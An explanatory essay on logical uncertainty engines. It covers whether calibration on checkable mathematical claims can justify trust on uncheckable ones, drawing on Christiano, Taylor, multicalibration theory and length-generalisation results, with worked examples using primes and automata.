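# Calibrating logical uncertainty engines on easy cases and trusting them on hard ones

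## What is a logical uncertainty engine, and why can it be tested only on easy claims?

A logical uncertainty engine is a learned system that takes a precisely stated mathematical claim and returns the probability that it is true. Given a quantity, such as a particular digit of pi, it returns a probability for each possible value. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor, two alignment researchers, were writing about it by early 2016. People can test the engine only on claims they can check, but it would be most useful on claims that are too hard to check in practice. Christiano and Taylor both asked whether good results on the checkable claims are a reason to trust the engine on the harder ones.

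### Uncertainty about fixed facts

In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) expects readers to give each of the ten possible values of the 10^100th digit of pi a probability of about 1/10. The digit is already determined, because a short program can generate the digits of pi one after another. The only obstacle to finding it is that nobody, as far as Yuan knows, has the computing power to run the program that far. No theorem supports the figure of 1/10 either, because mathematicians have never proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi.

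We can make the same kind of guess about whether a large number N is prime, even though its digits already determine the answer. Before we try any divisors, a reasonable probability is about 1/ln N, which is roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim whose truth follows from facts the reasoner already knows, but which the reasoner has not worked out. Someone wondering about a digit of pi, for example, has all the information needed and lacks only the computation. A coin toss is different because the person about to toss the coin lacks information about the force of the thumb and the currents in the air, and no amount of thinking will supply it. LessWrong's reference page *Logical Uncertainty* adds that people can easily picture the coin landing the other way but find it hard to picture a world in which a digit of pi is different. Logical uncertainty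 can remain even when no information is missing. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a reasoner who has a mathematical description that picks out exactly which universe it lives in, and who is still unsure of most of what follows from that description.

Ordinary probability theory cannot express this. Yuan gives the rules that a coherent assignment of probabilities to mathematical sentences must obey, once it takes some axioms for granted (say, the standard axioms of arithmetic):

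- A trivially true sentence has probability 1.
- Equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- For any sentences A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Suppose the 10^100th digit is 7. Then a very long calculation proves the sentence "the digit is 7" from the axioms. Given the axioms, a provable sentence is equivalent to a trivially true one, so by the second rule the two have the same probability, and by the first rule that probability is 1. The third rule then gives the other nine digits probability 0. The argument holds however long the calculation is. Anyone who assigns probability 1/10 to each digit has therefore broken the rules, and a reasoner who follows them must be logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every consequence of what it believes. Among mathematical claims, such a reasoner can be unsure only about those that the axioms leave undecided.

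Breaking the rules of probability causes problems. LessWrong's entry gives the example of a bet on whether a far-off digit of pi is odd, with a probability of one half on each side. One of the two possibilities is false, and in logic anything follows from a false statement, including that the bet pays a fortune. A reasoner who gives the false possibility a probability of one half and takes its consequences at face value will therefore pay an absurd price for the bet. Starting with inconsistent probabilities and correcting them as proofs come in doesn't help either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that no computable assignment is consistent with everything that follows from a rich enough theory, and that a reasoner who updates in the usual way on one proved theorem after another ends up with beliefs that swing wildly and never settle. Logical induction, a theory that Taylor and four colleagues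 published in 2016, replaces full coherence with a weaker condition that a computer program can meet.

### The engine and its training

Paul Christiano wanted to learn the engine from data, for reasons he gave in *Learning and logic*, an essay on his AI control blog. Programmers can already write systems that search for proofs, and can assign probabilities to sentences using hand-made rules. He thought these methods lagged far behind supervised learning (training a model on examples with known answers), partly because logic is often a poor format for thinking. For example, a sensible reasoner who is told a few facts about the order of X, Y and Z places three points on a line instead of storing every inequality separately. A learned engine could find such formats, and would improve as learning methods improved.

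Christiano wanted the engine because some tasks have no measure of success that a learner can observe. Most machine learning needs such a measure, such as a reward or a count of correct classifications. But if a machine reports the mass of the Higgs boson, its makers have no external way to check whether it has succeeded. Christiano expected people to want machines for many tasks of this kind. He saw logic as the simplest case in which to study them, because a logical goal is perfectly precise even when nobody can observe success. His toy example is a program f that takes two inputs and outputs 0 or 1. Given x, the machine should find a y for which f(x, y) = 1. If f runs quickly, the machine can try values and collect a reward when one works. If f would take centuries to run, the machine needs something close to an estimate of the probability that f(x, y) = 1. More ambitiously, he thought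 it might be possible to write a reasonable proxy for human preferences as a logical expression. The expression would be far too complex to evaluate, so a machine could act on it only by estimating its value.

Taylor treated the engine as one component that an aligned AI system might need. She worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had a more theoretical interest in the subject. In a 2016 document on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, MIRI's researchers described assigning probabilities to logical sentences as the simplest formal setting for studying reasoners with limited powers of deduction, such as a system that is unsure what various computer programs do.

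Christiano describes the simple way to train the engine. The checker, meaning whoever trains or tests the engine with limited computation, samples a claim and gets a probability from the engine. The checker then computes whether the claim is true and adjusts the engine so that it would have put more probability on the right answer. The checker repeats this for many claims.

Scoring an engine by how much probability it puts on the right answer requires a formula, which statisticians call a scoring rule. Christiano mentions the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the engine gave to what turned out to be true. Another common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Better predictions get higher log scores and lower Brier scores.

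An engine might assign a probability of 80% to the claim "the 100th decimal digit of pi is odd". The digit is 9, so the claim is true. The log score is ln 0.8, about −0.22, and the Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the digit had been even, the log score would have been ln 0.2, about −1.61, and the Brier score would have been 0.64.

Both rules are proper, which means that an engine gets its best average score by stating the probability it actually has grounds for. Suppose that the engine cannot tell the claims in some large batch apart, and that 80% of them are true. It has to give them all the same probability, and its average scores depend on which one it picks:

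| Stated probability | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| 95% | 0.18 | −0.64 |
| 100% | 0.20 | minus infinity |

In the Brier column, if a fraction p of the claims is true and the engine states probability q for each, the average score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Stating q = p makes the first term zero, and the second term doesn't depend on q. As the last row shows, calling a single false claim certain makes the engine's log score permanently infinitely bad, whereas the Brier penalty for any one mistake is at most 1.

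Neither formula can be computed without knowing whether the claim is true. Finding the 100th digit of pi takes a moment, but nobody can compute the 10^100th, so a prediction about that digit can't be scored. Measuring calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies of truth, requires the same information. A claim is easy if the checker has enough computing power to determine whether it is true, and hard otherwise. A bigger computer would make more claims easy, but some would still be hard. The engine is useful only for hard claims, since the checker could settle an easy one by running the computation.

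### Taylor's three situations

Taylor described a more general form of this difficulty in a post dated 5 March 2016 on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the LessWrong forum. She considered an AI system with a component that a machine has to learn because it is too complex for people to specify by hand. She asked how far the system's correct operation depends on transfer, which means the component performing well on a kind of input that was absent from its training.

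In the most favourable case it does not depend on transfer, because the component affects the rest of the system only through behaviour that is easy to test. Her example is a component that predicts how a person would answer a question after thinking for a short time. The system draws an answer from the predicted distribution and uses it in place of the person's own. If two predictors disagree significantly, someone can eventually find out which is better by asking the person questions.

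Taylor made "testable" more precise with a thought experiment in which one of ten candidate components is good and nothing is guaranteed about the other nine. The behaviour is testable if the checker can turn these ten into a single component about as good as the good one, with some extra work. For the predictor, the extra work is asking the person a number of questions on which the candidates disagree. The method works because the checker could have asked any of the questions, even though it never asks most of them.

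The definition is stricter than it may look. Taylor's other testable component is a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting the values. But if the larger system then uses the solution for something else, correctness may be too weak a test, since some correct solutions might make the rest of the system behave badly.

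The logical uncertainty engine belongs to a less comfortable case, in which the checker can't test the behaviour that matters but can test similar behaviour. Taylor's companion example changes the predictor only slightly. Paying a person to think about a question for two weeks is too expensive, so the checker tests the predictor on shorter periods, and the system then relies on its predictions of what the person would say after ten weeks. Similarly, the checker tests the engine on numbers simple enough to compute, and the system relies on it for numbers that are too hard to compute. If there are ten candidate engines, the checker can discard any that do badly on easy claims. But if the remaining engines disagree about a hard claim, the checker can't determine which to keep with any computation within its budget.

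Taylor still saw some hope, because easy and hard claims are analogous, so a component that does well on easy claims may also do well on hard ones. She contrasted this with a worse case, in which the behaviour that matters has no testable analogue. Suppose somebody wants an AI to maximise the number of paperclips, and has it build a model of the world and locate the concept "paperclip" inside that model. The checker can test whether the concept predicts what pictures of paperclips look like, but success on that test is little evidence of how the concept will apply to plans for manufacturing paperclips with technology that does not exist yet. She thought learning human values had the same problem, because a model can predict what people do without having identified what they value. The engine is in a better position because hard claims have the same form as easy ones, and a large enough computation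 would settle many of them.

The worry also applies outside mathematics. The first topic in a research agenda by Taylor et al. (2016) is how to train systems to detect when their training data leave the right answer to a new case badly under-determined. An engine with that ability could at least flag the hard claims for which the easy ones gave it little guidance.

### Christiano's objection

Christiano had already considered training on easy claims in *Learning and logic*, and listed it among the inadequate responses to his problem. He objected that the engine would have no training on sentences too complex to evaluate, and that its makers would probably have to train it on toy examples much easier than anything they cared about. He was also sceptical of relying on learning algorithms in a domain "where it is impossible to even tell whether they are generalizing correctly". This last objection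 is more serious. Many learned systems meet inputs unlike their training data, and their makers find and repair the failures, but nobody could find the failures of an engine that went wrong only on hard claims.

He conceded that this kind of generalisation was plausible for simple functions, such as multiplication. A system that learns to multiply short numbers might pick up the actual rule, which is the same for long numbers. But he denied that assigning probabilities to logical sentences resembles this. Doing it well draws on a wide range of mental abilities, so the learned estimator would be large and messy, and he would have been "completely unsurprised" to see many models that did well on easy sentences behave pathologically on very challenging ones. The concession does little to weaken his argument, because a checker can multiply long numbers too, and so can find out whether the system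 has learned the rule.

Christiano offered this objection as a judgement about what learning algorithms tend to do, without experiment or proof. Others hoped that easy and hard claims are similar enough for an engine calibrated on the easy ones to be reliable on the hard ones, but this was no better supported when Taylor wrote. She quoted Christiano's objection and said she shared his pessimism.

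Christiano also considered training the engine on people's best guesses about hard claims, since the answers aren't available. The engine would then see hard claims in training, but it would learn to predict the guesses, mistakes included, and he thought this gained nothing for controlling AI. He preferred to look for a method that didn't require trusting the engine on hard claims without evidence, and sketched one in which a second learner searches for contradictions among the engine's probabilities. Taylor also strongly preferred approaches that don't rely on transfer from easy claims to hard ones, though she allowed that relying on it might prove unavoidable in practice.

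## What does calibration mean for facts that are already fixed?

An engine is calibrated on a set of claims if about 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are true, and likewise for every other probability it gives. This definition doesn't involve chance, so it also applies to a set of mathematical claims, a definite share of which are true.

If a set contains only one claim, the share of true claims in it is either 0 or 100%. For example, 10^100 + 267 is prime, so an engine would be calibrated on that claim alone only if it gave it a probability of 100%. An engine calibrated on every claim taken singly would therefore have to know all the answers already. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes the same difficulty outside mathematics. Alice will either die within the next year or she won't, and because each case has at most one outcome, nobody can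 measure an individual probability directly.

People usually get round this by looking at similar cases, but then the answer depends on which cases they count as similar. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The statistician Philip Dawid, in *On Individual Risk* (2014), gives the example of a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. The two figures will usually differ, and both are reasonable. The number 10^100 + 267 also belongs to many sets:

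- Of all the numbers near 10^100, about 0.43% are prime.
- Of those that end in 7, about 1.09% are prime.
- Of those that 2, 3, 5 and 7 do not divide, about 1.90% are prime.

An engine that gave any one of these figures could be calibrated on the corresponding set.

To measure calibration, the checker sorts the claims into piles according to the probability v that the engine gave them. The checker compares v with the share of true claims in each pile, and adds up the gaps, counting large piles for more. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) calls the total the expected calibration error:

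ECE = sum over v of |v − share of true claims in pile v| × (size of pile v as a share of all claims)

If an engine gave every claim a slightly different probability, sorting claims by exact probability would leave only one in each group, so in practice the checker groups claims with similar probabilities.

### Two engines on the primes up to one million

Suppose the engine's task is to give the probability that a random number near N is prime. The checker tests it on the numbers from 3 to one million, of which 7.85% are prime. Engine A gives 7.85% for every N. Engine B gives 1/ln N, which the prime number theorem says is very nearly the right density when N is large. (The range starts at 3 because 1/ln 2 is greater than 1.)

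| Numbers | Share that are prime | Engine A | Engine B, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1,000 | 16.73% | 7.85% | 17.63% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 11.79% | 7.85% | 11.87% |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 9.29% | 7.85% | 9.32% |
| 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 7.66% | 7.85% | 7.67% |
| Whole range | 7.85% | 7.85% | 7.86% |

Engine A is calibrated on the whole range because it assigns every claim the same probability, which matches the share of claims that are true. Its errors cancel, since it predicts about 1,740 too few primes below 100,000 and about 1,740 too many above. When the checker groups the numbers by size, A is miscalibrated in every row, and it is off by almost 9 percentage points in the first. Engine B is well calibrated in every row except the first, where the numbers are too small for the formula to be accurate.

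Anyone who knows the base rate (the overall share of true claims) can do what A does. Dawid describes a place where it rains exactly every second day. A forecaster who always announces 50% there is perfectly calibrated, and so is one with a crystal ball who announces 0% or 100% and is always right. On the odd days alone, only the second forecaster is calibrated, because it rains on all of those days or on none.

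A forecaster can also improve its calibration record by making worse forecasts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that a reasoner can give 80% to claims it is sure are true, to raise the share of its 80% claims that are true. Suppose an engine has given 80% to 100 claims and only 70 of them were true. If it then gives 80% to 50 claims it knows are true, 120 of the 150 claims are true, and its calibration at 80% is perfect.

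A proper scoring rule penalises this trick, because each of the 50 claims now has a Brier score of 0.04 instead of 0. But an average score can also hide large errors. Over the numbers up to one million, A and B both have a Brier score of about 0.072. Nine tenths of those numbers lie in the last band, where A is wrong by only 0.2 points on average, so its large errors on small numbers hardly affect the overall score.

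### Which groups are fair?

Engine B passes when the checker groups numbers by size but fails when the checker groups them by last digit. Near one million, it gives every number about a 7.2% chance of being prime, but about 18% of the numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are prime and none of the others are. An engine that used last digits could still fail under a finer grouping. The checker could keep refining the groups until all the primes were in one and all the composites in another, at which point only an engine that got every answer right would pass.

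So someone has to decide which groups are fair, and Dawid proposes that the tester may use any group the forecaster's information is enough to pick out. A weather forecaster who knows the past weather should be calibrated on "Tuesdays after two days of rain", but need not be on "days when it turned out to rain". Dawid concludes that a correct probability is always relative to some information. Someone with more information will have different correct probabilities, which vary around the less informed ones and average out to them. This holds even if the world is deterministic and full information would make every probability 0 or 100%.

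In mathematics, engines are limited by computation rather than information, and they differ only in how much they work out from the digits of N. For a number near 10^100, an engine that uses only its size should give a 0.43% probability of being prime. An engine with time to divide by 2, 3, 5 and 7 should give 0% if any of them divides the number and 1.90% if none does, which still averages 0.43% across numbers of that size. An engine with time for a full primality test should give 0% or 100%.

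*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case. Half of the cases in a population are certain to have a positive outcome and the other half certain not to, but no efficient computation can guess which half a case belongs to noticeably better than a coin toss. An observer with limited computing power can then do no better than assign 50% to every case, and would not notice if someone replaced the fixed outcomes with real coin tosses.

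A probability between 0 and 100% therefore involves a claim about what quick computation can achieve. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) make this explicit in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, using a sequence of enormous powers of 3. They expect about 30.1% of these numbers to begin with a 1. But 30.1% is the best probability for each number only if that frequency is right and there is no pattern that a quick computation could use to do better on part of the sequence. They assume, but do not prove, that there is no such pattern.

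### Calibration in many groups at once

Computer scientists have turned this idea into a standard that a learned predictor can meet. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) is concerned with discrimination. In its example, a lender's algorithm gives every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the algorithm is calibrated on the community, just as engine A is calibrated on the numbers up to one million, but the lender turns away members who would have repaid.

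They called their remedy multicalibration. The checker chooses a family of groups, which may overlap. A predictor is multicalibrated for that family if it is calibrated, up to a small error, within every group. Calibration within every possible group would require nearly perfect predictions, so they include only groups that a limited computation, such as a small decision tree, can identify from the data about each case. For prime numbers, the family could contain every group defined by size and last digit. Engine A would fail because of the size groups, and engine B because of the last-digit groups.

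Dwork and colleagues proved that multicalibration is equivalent to passing a kind of blind test. An observer sees a claim, the engine's probability for it, and a verdict of "true" or "false", which is either the real verdict or the result of tossing a coin weighted by that probability. If no observer in some limited family can tell the two kinds of verdict apart, the engine is multicalibrated for a closely related family of groups, and the converse also holds. Engine A fails because an observer can look at numbers below 1,000 and count how often the verdict is "prime", which is 16.7% of the time with real verdicts and 7.85% with A's weighted coin.

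Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that learns a multicalibrated predictor from examples with known outcomes. It repeatedly finds a group in which the current predictions are miscalibrated and corrects them, until no such group is left. The stronger guarantee needs more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that halving the tolerated error takes about four times as many examples for ordinary calibration, and about eight times as many for multicalibration if the number of groups may grow as the tolerance shrinks. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), estimating the multicalibration error of a given predictor, such as somebody else's engine, can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated one.

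For logical uncertainty, though, the main limitation is that the guarantee covers only the distribution the examples came from. The usual measure of multicalibration error weights each group by its share of that distribution. Engine A's error of almost 9 points on the numbers below 1,000 adds only about 0.009 points to this measure, because those numbers make up a thousandth of the range. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid weighting by considering only groups above a certain fraction of the population, which leaves out very small groups. If the checker draws examples only from below one million, larger numbers have no weight, so an engine can give them any probability without affecting its multicalibration error.

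### A third engine

Engine C gives 1/ln N up to one million and stays at 7.24% above that. Below one million it is identical to B, so it passes every test in that range that B passes, however the checker chooses the groups. But near 10^100 the true share of primes is about 0.43%, so B is still correct and C's probability is almost 17 times too high.

This is consistent with a theorem that Dawid proved in 1982, because the theorem concerns an endless sequence of cases. If two forecasters use the same information, and both are calibrated on every group that this information can pick out, their forecasts must converge as the sequence continues. B and C do not converge, so they cannot both be calibrated by size over all the whole numbers. But a checker who stops at one million has seen only a finite number of cases, and Dawid notes that changing any finite number of forecasts does not affect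 a forecaster's long-run calibration.

In this example the checker can also use fast primality tests on numbers near 10^100. Each test takes a fraction of a second, so these claims are easy too. Anyone who believed C would expect about 72 primes among 1,000 random numbers of that size, but the checker would find about 4. The checker has to compare probabilities with frequencies, because a Brier score alone could mislead. C's average Brier score near 10^100 is about 0.009, far better than the 0.072 it gets below one million, because primes are so rare there that any low probability scores well. B's score is better still, at about 0.004.

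Other questions have no fast test. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the first digit of 3↑↑↑3, a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. This number is a power of 3, and mathematicians have proved that about 30.1% of the powers of 3 begin with a 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore regard 30.1% as the only reasonable probability that 3↑↑↑3 begins with a 1, and think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the digit. Suppose one engine gives every power of 3 a 30.1% probability of beginning with a 1. A second engine does the same for every power whose first digit a computer can find, but gives 90% for the rest. The two engines have identical records on every claim that anyone can check, so the argument for preferring the first comes from the mathematics of powers of 3 and not from their records.

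### Claims that are true or false together

An engine that gives the right probabilities can also look badly calibrated if many of the claims are true or false together. Garrabrant and colleagues show this in *Logical Induction* with a sequence of claims in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the claims in a cluster are equivalent to one statement, that a certain digit of pi is even. The digits lie so far out that the engine can't predict them, so it should give every claim a probability of 50%.

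Each new cluster makes up about 90% of all the claims so far. When its digit turns out to be even, at least 90% of the whole record is true, and when the digit is odd, at most about 10% is. Suppose that the first four digits are even, odd, even and odd:

| Claims so far | True claims so far | Frequency of truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 11 | 1 | 9% |
| 111 | 101 | 91% |
| 1,111 | 101 | 9% |

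If the digits keep behaving like coin tosses, the frequency of truth never settles down. The engine gives 50% throughout, which is the best it can do, but it appears well calibrated only at the rare moments when the frequency passes through 50%. Garrabrant and colleagues consider judging the engine by its conditional probabilities instead, the probability of each claim given the truth of all the earlier ones. They reject this because they want a reasonable probability for the claim itself. Recovering it would require combining the conditional probabilities for every possible pattern of earlier truths, and because the number of patterns doubles with each claim, small errors would swamp the answer. Their calibration theorems apply when the frequency settles down or when the engine learns earlier answers in time.

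A checker who knew about the clusters could test one claim from each, but 1,111 claims would then provide only four independent results. The checker may not know about them, because mathematical claims that look unrelated can be equivalent. For example, mathematicians have found many statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of the primes. If a test set contained a thousand of them, a proof or refutation of the conjecture would settle all thousand the same way.

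## Why does passing every easy test not certify the hard cases?

Engines B and C gave identical probabilities for every number up to one million, so no test in that range could separate them. A checker faces the same problem with any engine and any limit on computation. Suppose a checker has computed the truth of a thousand claims, and an engine got all of them right. For ten claims that the checker has not computed, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns of answers. For each pattern, somebody could build an engine that copies the first one on the original thousand claims and gives that pattern on the ten new ones. All 1,024 engines have a perfect record, but only one is right about all ten new claims.

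A checker usually has some idea of what the true rule is like and can dismiss most of these engines because they don't fit it. But Chenxiao Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that even when the checker has narrowed the candidates to three rules in advance, a finite record may not settle which one is true.

### One exception, arbitrarily far away

One of their examples has a claim for every whole number. The candidate rules are "every claim is false" and, for each number j, "only claim j is true". With 1 for true and 0 for false, these are the all-zero function and the functions that equal 1 at a single point and 0 elsewhere.

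A learner could assume that every claim is false until it sees a true one. If every claim is false, the learner is right from the start. If claim j is the one exception, the learner becomes right when the checker reaches j. Either way, it ends up with the correct rule. But if every claim is false, no one can ever certify that the rule is correct, because even after a billion false claims, infinitely many other rules still fit, each with its exception further on.

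### Growing regions of checked claims

The general setting has an infinite list of yes-or-no claims, a class of candidate rules that includes the true one, and a series of ever-larger finite regions that together cover all the claims. For each region, the learner sees the correct answer to every claim in it, then produces a rule that must be right about every claim, including those outside the region. For an engine, the regions could be the claims that a checker can settle in an hour, a day and a year.

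The learner has error-free answers, the class of candidates, and unlimited computing power. It can therefore fail only because the answers inside the region do not determine the answers outside it.

Chenxiao Yang and colleagues ask how many levels the learner needs, and the answer depends on how much the checker wants to know beforehand. Suppose the checker only requires the learner to settle on the true rule eventually, at a level that may differ from rule to rule and that nobody can predict. This is possible exactly when the class is countable, meaning that its rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. The learner picks the first rule on the list that fits all the answers so far. If the true rule is number 50, each of the 49 rules before it is wrong about some claim. Once the region includes one such claim for each of them, the learner picks number 50 and never changes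 its choice. Conversely, a successful learner must produce each rule in response to some finite record of answers, and there are only countably many finite records, so the class must be countable.

Countability is a very weak requirement. Every computer program is a finite text, so the rules that programs can carry out form a countable class. The guarantee is also weak, because the checker cannot tell when the learner has found the correct rule.

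A checker with limited resources wants to know in advance which level is enough, whichever candidate rule is true. Such a level exists exactly when the class of candidates is finite, in which case the checker can use the highest level that any rule needs. If the class is infinite, no region is large enough, because a region of k claims allows only 2^k patterns of answers, so some rules must share a pattern. Twenty checked claims, for example, can separate at most 1,048,576 rules. When two rules share a pattern, the learner receives the same data under both, so it gives the same output and is wrong for at least one of them.

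The level also depends on the order in which the checker reveals the claims. With infinitely many claims and more than two candidate rules, no level is enough for every order. Take three rules: no claim is true, only the even-numbered claims are true, and only the claims whose numbers are multiples of three are true. The first two agree about every odd-numbered claim, so a checker who starts with a billion of those will learn nothing about which of the two rules is correct.

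Given any three rules, at least two agree on each claim, because a claim has only two possible answers. Three rules form only three pairs, so over infinitely many claims, some pair must agree infinitely often. The checker could reveal any number of those claims first without distinguishing the two rules. A class of two rules can avoid this problem if one is the exact opposite of the other, because a single answer then settles which is true.

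This matters for an engine because its checker doesn't choose the order. Easy claims come first because they take less work to check, and nothing ensures that they are informative. Chenxiao Yang and colleagues show that for any infinite countable class, some orders let m levels separate the first m rules on the list, while others make the required level grow faster than any rate chosen in advance. They warn that a guarantee proved for inputs ordered by length may not hold for inputs ordered by the difficulty of theorems, which is close to the order an engine's checker has to follow.

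### Allowing some errors

A useful engine doesn't have to be right about everything, so the same paper considers learners that may make mistakes. Each claim has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and a rule's error is the total weight of the claims it gets wrong. If the order is fixed, any rule that fits the answers so far has an error no larger than the total weight of the unchecked claims. That weight shrinks towards zero as the checked region grows, so every rule that fits eventually has a small error.

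This bound doesn't help with an engine meant for hard claims. Someone using the engine for those claims cares about its errors on them, and so should put all the weight there. The unchecked claims then have weight 1, and the bound holds even if the engine is wrong about every hard claim.

Allowing some error does not produce a level that is enough for every order either. Suppose that two rules agree on infinitely many claims and disagree on claims with a total weight of 10%. As long as the checker reveals only claims on which the rules agree, the learner gives the same output whichever rule is true. On each disputed claim, that output contradicts one rule or the other. Its errors under the two possibilities therefore add up to at least 10%, so one of them is at least 5%.

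Random sampling has the same problem. If there are finitely many candidates and every claim has some chance of appearing in training, a large enough sample gives a small error with high probability. Chenxiao Yang and colleagues show that if some claims can never appear, this guarantee can fail at every sample size, even when infinitely many other claims can appear. A checker has to leave hard claims out of the sample because it has no answers for them.

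### Structure that licenses extrapolation

Finitely many checked cases can settle infinitely many others if the checker knows enough about the true rule. Suppose the checker knows that a quantity is a polynomial in n of degree at most 2, and finds the values 1, 3 and 6 at n = 1, 2 and 3. The only such polynomial is n(n + 1)/2, so the checker also knows the exact value at n = 10^100.

Values at d + 1 different points determine a polynomial of degree at most d. The difference between two such polynomials also has degree at most d, so it has at most d zeros unless it is zero everywhere. Two different polynomials therefore cannot agree at d + 1 points.

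The three values determine the polynomial only because its degree is limited to 2. If the degree might be 3, then n(n + 1)/2 + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) fits the three values equally well for every number c. At n = 10^100, choosing c = 1 instead of c = 0 changes the prediction by about 10^300.

Chenxiao Yang and colleagues use the degree-one case, straight lines with whole-number coefficients. There are infinitely many such lines, but any two points on a line identify it, in any order, because two different lines cross at most once. This is consistent with their result about order, because here the learner sees only true claims of the form "this point lies on the line". A true claim eliminates every line that misses the point, while a false one eliminates only the lines that pass through it, and a checker could keep presenting false ones forever.

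A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string of 0s and 1s one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and answers yes or no according to the state it finishes in. Chen, Ma and Li (2025) proved in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* that if an automaton has at most c states, its answers on all strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols determine its answers on every string.

An automaton needs two states to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Anyone who knows that two states are enough can identify the rule by testing all seven strings of at most two symbols, including the empty string. If they know only that ten states are enough, they have to test strings of up to 18 symbols, of which there are 524,287. This works only if they are right about the number of states. An automaton with 1,000 states could match the two-state one on every string of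 fewer than 400 symbols and answer no to every longer string.

### Can anyone compute how far to check?

For automata, a formula gives the input length up to which a checker needs to test. Chen and colleagues asked which other kinds of rule have such a formula. They assume that every rule has a written description whose complexity can be measured, for example by its length, and that only finitely many descriptions fall below any given complexity. A checker who knows a limit on the true rule's complexity then has finitely many candidates, so some input length must be enough to separate them, and the problem is to find that length.

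They proved that a computer can calculate a sufficient length exactly when it can decide whether two descriptions give the same rule. Suppose a program can calculate a sufficient length. Given two descriptions, it calculates the length for the more complex one and compares their answers on every input up to that length. If any answers differ, so do the rules; otherwise the rules are the same, because the length is sufficient to reveal any difference. Conversely, a program that can recognise identical rules can go through every pair of different rules below the complexity limit and search for the shortest input on which they disagree. Each search must end because the rules differ, and the longest of these inputs gives a sufficient length.

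The results for different kinds of rule are very far apart:

| Kind of rule | What the checker must know | What settles the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | Degree is at most d | Any d + 1 values |
| Finite automaton | It has at most c states | All strings up to length 2c − 2 |
| Transformer that rounds at every step | A limit on its size | All strings up to a length exponential in the size |
| Context-free grammar | A limit on its size | A finite length that no program can calculate or bound |
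| C-RASP program of depth two | A limit on its size | A finite length that no program can calculate or bound |

Context-free grammars are systems of rewriting rules that linguists and programmers use to describe syntax. Transformers are the type of neural network behind current language models. The last row and the result for transformers come from Andy Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*. (Andy Yang and Chenxiao Yang are different people.)

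C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs answer yes or no to a string, mostly by counting. At each position, a program can read the letter there, count the positions so far that meet some condition, add or subtract such counts, compare the result with a constant, and join conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Its answer at the last position is its answer for the string. For example, one program checks whether brackets balance and never nest more than four deep, with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. It checks that the number of a's minus the number of b's lies between 0 and 4 at every position and equals 0 at the end. This program has depth two because it counts letters and then uses those counts in a second check over every position.

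C-RASP programs can express exactly the same rules as an idealised transformer that rounds its numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention, the step that combines information from different positions. Results about one therefore apply to the other.

Andy Yang and colleagues proved their result using Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a method for deciding whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for all such equations. They convert any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution.

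It first breaks the equation into steps of three kinds: x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. A string represents the value of each variable by the number of times its letter appears. Addition is easy to check, because the program only has to verify that the x's and y's together are as many as the z's. For multiplication, the string begins with the x's and continues with one block for each y. The equation 2 · 3 = 6 becomes

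xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

where the spaces are only for readability and the capitals are extra letters that help with the counting. The program checks that at every y, the z's so far outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's, and that at every Y the two are equal again. This forces each block to contain as many z's as there are x's, so the total number of z's is the product. Finally, the program joins the strings for all the steps and checks that each variable has the same value throughout.

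If the equation has no solution, this program outputs no on every string. If a checker could calculate a sufficient length for C-RASP, it could run the program on every string up to that length, see whether it ever output yes, and so solve Hilbert's problem. No algorithm can solve that problem, so no computable bound exists. As in the example of the single exception, one candidate rule always outputs no, and another first outputs yes so far out that no general method can determine where the checker can stop.

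Chen and colleagues had found computable bounds for C-RASP programs of depth one and some restricted programs of depth two. The results are consistent because Andy Yang and colleagues show that these restricted programs cannot express the bracket rule.

Real computers round at every step, including inside attention. Transformers that round this way can count only up to a threshold, and it is possible to compute how long the test strings must be to certify them on all longer strings. But this length grows exponentially with the size of the network, and in the worst case no shorter length is enough. For example, a transformer with p bits of precision can check whether a string contains at least 2^p copies of the letter a. On every string shorter than 2^p symbols, about 4.3 billion for p = 32, it gives the same output as a transformer that always outputs "no". A tester can calculate this limit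 but cannot feasibly test every string below it.

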